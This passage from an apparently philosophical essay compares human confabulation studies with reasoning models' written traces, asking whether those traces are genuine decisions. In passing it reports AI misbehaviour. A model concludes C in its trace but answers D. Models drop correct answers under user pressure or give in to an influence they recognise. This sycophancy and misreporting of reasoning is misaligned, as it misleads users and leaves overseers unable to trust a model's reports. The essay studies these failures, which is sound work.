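Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, add that an act can be wrong because it risks harm, as drunk driving is wrong even if the driver gets home safely. They found a correlation of 0.64 between how likely people thought harm had been and how wrong they judged a version of the story about cousins, but in their next experiment disgust predicted the verdict better than perceived risk did (0.80 against 0.61). People who are disgusted by an act may also overestimate its risks. Drawing attention to possible harms made people judge such acts more harshly, which is stronger evidence that risk was one of their reasons.

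Royzman and colleagues estimate that dumbfounding almost disappears once people's real beliefs are taken into account. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (*Just wrong?*, 2023) reply that half of the people excluded under Royzman's criteria should have been counted. With more accurate criteria, some dumbfounding remained. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to classify some acts as wrong through repetition, without ever discussing why. Such a verdict would be a harder case for agentialists than the man who remembers that Madrid is the capital of Spain. He once had a reason that he has forgotten, but someone who learned a taboo through repetition may never have had one, and a model's stored answers raise the same problem.

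### Whether saying "I'll do it" is deciding

People in these experiments give their reasons after choosing, whereas a trace comes before the answer and so can help cause it. Inner speech is a closer human parallel, though the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that even inner speech doesn't decide anything by itself.

Rimkevičius (2019), in *The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will*, defends Carruthers's wider theory that people learn of their own judgments and decisions by interpreting evidence such as sensations and inner speech, much as they interpret other people. Rimkevičius defines a decision as whatever event ends a person's practical reasoning and leaves her with an intention.

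Carruthers thinks inner speech doesn't meet this kind of definition. Suppose a woman is considering a job offer and says to herself, "I'll do it." To act on those words, she has to understand them as a commitment and want to do what she has committed herself to. Both steps usually happen unconsciously. Because they come between the sentence and her intention, the sentence didn't end her reasoning, and she made the real decision either before or after saying it.

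One possible reply is that an act can settle a matter even if its effect depends on something else. A tenant's signature binds her only because of contract law, but she still commits to renting the apartment by signing.

Carruthers's argument is about people, so applying it to traces is an extrapolation. When a model writes "so the answer is C", that sentence also needs further processing before it can affect the answer. The experiments with user pressure showed that a model can conclude C in its trace and then answer D. If Carruthers is right, no sentence in the trace is the decision, but the answer may still depend on what the sentences say, so his argument is compatible with the causal condition. It is harder to reconcile with the commitment condition, because a written conclusion determines the answer only if later processing treats it as a conclusion.

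*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) applies a similar view of self-knowledge to language models. It counts a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. A Gemini model that claimed to have read its poem aloud several times failed this test. Another passed when it correctly inferred from its own writing style that its sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, was low. By this standard, a model can learn about itself by reading its own output, but what it learns needn't be a decision it has made.

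### Whether reflection makes a verdict better

Some agentialists, such as Burge, connect authority with the ability to examine one's own beliefs critically. In *On Reflection* (2012), the philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that reflecting on a belief is just another psychological process, which can be as unreliable as the one that produced the belief. A person who examines a belief may simply find new arguments for it and become more confident. And if every belief needed a reflective check before she could trust it, the check would need one too, and so on without end.

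The same doubt applies when a model writes "wait, let me double-check", though Kornblith wasn't discussing reasoning models either. Those words don't show that the model has really tested its answer. When Li, Yang and colleagues asked models to verify their reasoning, one became much more accurate on a logic task and another much less. Kornblith's argument is a reason to judge a check by the errors it catches, but it doesn't show that checking is useless, since an imperfect check can still remove more errors than it adds.

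### What agentialists can reply

Agentialists can say that first-person authority is a norm with exceptions. We normally accept what people say about their own beliefs and intentions, and a few mistaken claims about photographs don't make us wrong to do so. But listeners may not recognize the exceptions, since participants who defended swapped faces sounded as sure as anyone else. The norm is reasonable only if such failures are uncommon where it matters, and the results with homes and movies are some evidence that they are.

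This reply works less well for a reasoning model. If the entitlement comes from being a rational agent, we would first have to establish that the model is one. A norm based on a good track record would be easier to extend to models, but each kind of task would probably need its own record. Evidence that a model's answers to long calculations depend on its written steps isn't grounds for trusting the reasons it gives for rejecting a loan.

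Another reply is that a verdict belongs to a person if she can revise it when her reasons change, whatever first produced it. A shopper who picked the rightmost stockings because of their position might still put them back if she found a hole. This explains how verdicts that come from habit or memory can be a person's own. But it is about what the verdict rests on now, so it doesn't make her original explanation true.

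The same reply would protect a model whose answer changes for good reasons, and researchers can test for this if they use reasons the model accepts. Royzman's students kept their verdict after being told that no harm had occurred, but they didn't believe this, so they weren't failing to respond to reasons. A model that keeps its answer after an inserted objection may likewise have found the objection weak. A changed answer doesn't show that a model responds to good reasons either, since many models abandon correct answers when a user asks if they are sure.

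Agentialists can also point out that a person who learns what influenced her verdict can reject it or endorse it again. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated faces and later had to justify some ratings that the researchers had secretly changed. They missed nearly 41% of the changes. But after learning that some ratings were false, they gave the altered rating as their own in only 3% of trials and could still return to their original ratings, or something close to them.

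Disowning an influence is less impressive if the person would agree that any suggested influence had affected them. When Nisbett and Wilson asked students directly about the word pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably affected them. For some target words, more students reported an influence than the pairs could have affected. Endorsing a verdict again has a similar weakness, because the new reasons may be further rationalizations, as Kornblith would warn.

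A researcher could give a model the same opportunity by telling it, after it answered, that a professor's remark had changed its answer. This claim would be true in half of the cases and false in the rest. A model that withdrew its answer whether or not the claim was true would only be deferring to the user. If a model reconsidered mainly when the claim was true, or found good independent reasons for the same answer, the reply would apply to it too. The trained model in the donut example recognized the user's influence but gave in to it.

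### Stakes, memory and later conduct

People may be more careful about choices that matter more than which stockings look best. Grassi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar chocolate brands, and adults noticed almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct. But offering money made no clear difference in their own experiment. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that adolescents immediately noticed 11.1% of changes on questions more relevant to them and 9.5% on less relevant ones. Higher stakes can also give people a stronger motive to rationalize. It is unclear whether a model has any stake in its answer, but training can reward it for pleasing a user, which may distort its reasoning in much the same way.

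A model can have a better record of its deliberation than a person does. It can attend to every word of the trace while the trace remains in its context, whereas someone who glanced at two strangers' faces may soon forget which she preferred. But some systems remove the trace before the user's next message. If the user then asks why the model gave its answer, the model may have to reconstruct its reasons from the question and answer, as the shoppers perhaps did.

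People also have to answer for their decisions. A woman who says she will take a job can expect others to rely on her word and to blame her if she backs out without a good reason. For McGeer, being answerable in this way is part of what gives people authority over their own minds. It can also make them defend a bad decision. But Rimkevičius notes that Carruthers's theory rules out any moral responsibility that depends on conscious decisions.

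Within one task, a model can stick to a plan, correct it or explain why it dropped it. A new conversation usually starts from the same weights with no record of what the model concluded earlier, so an influence it rejected before may sway it again. A person who learns about the effect of position may forget it just as quickly, but if she buys the rightmost stockings again, we can remind her of what she said last time and ask her to justify her choice.
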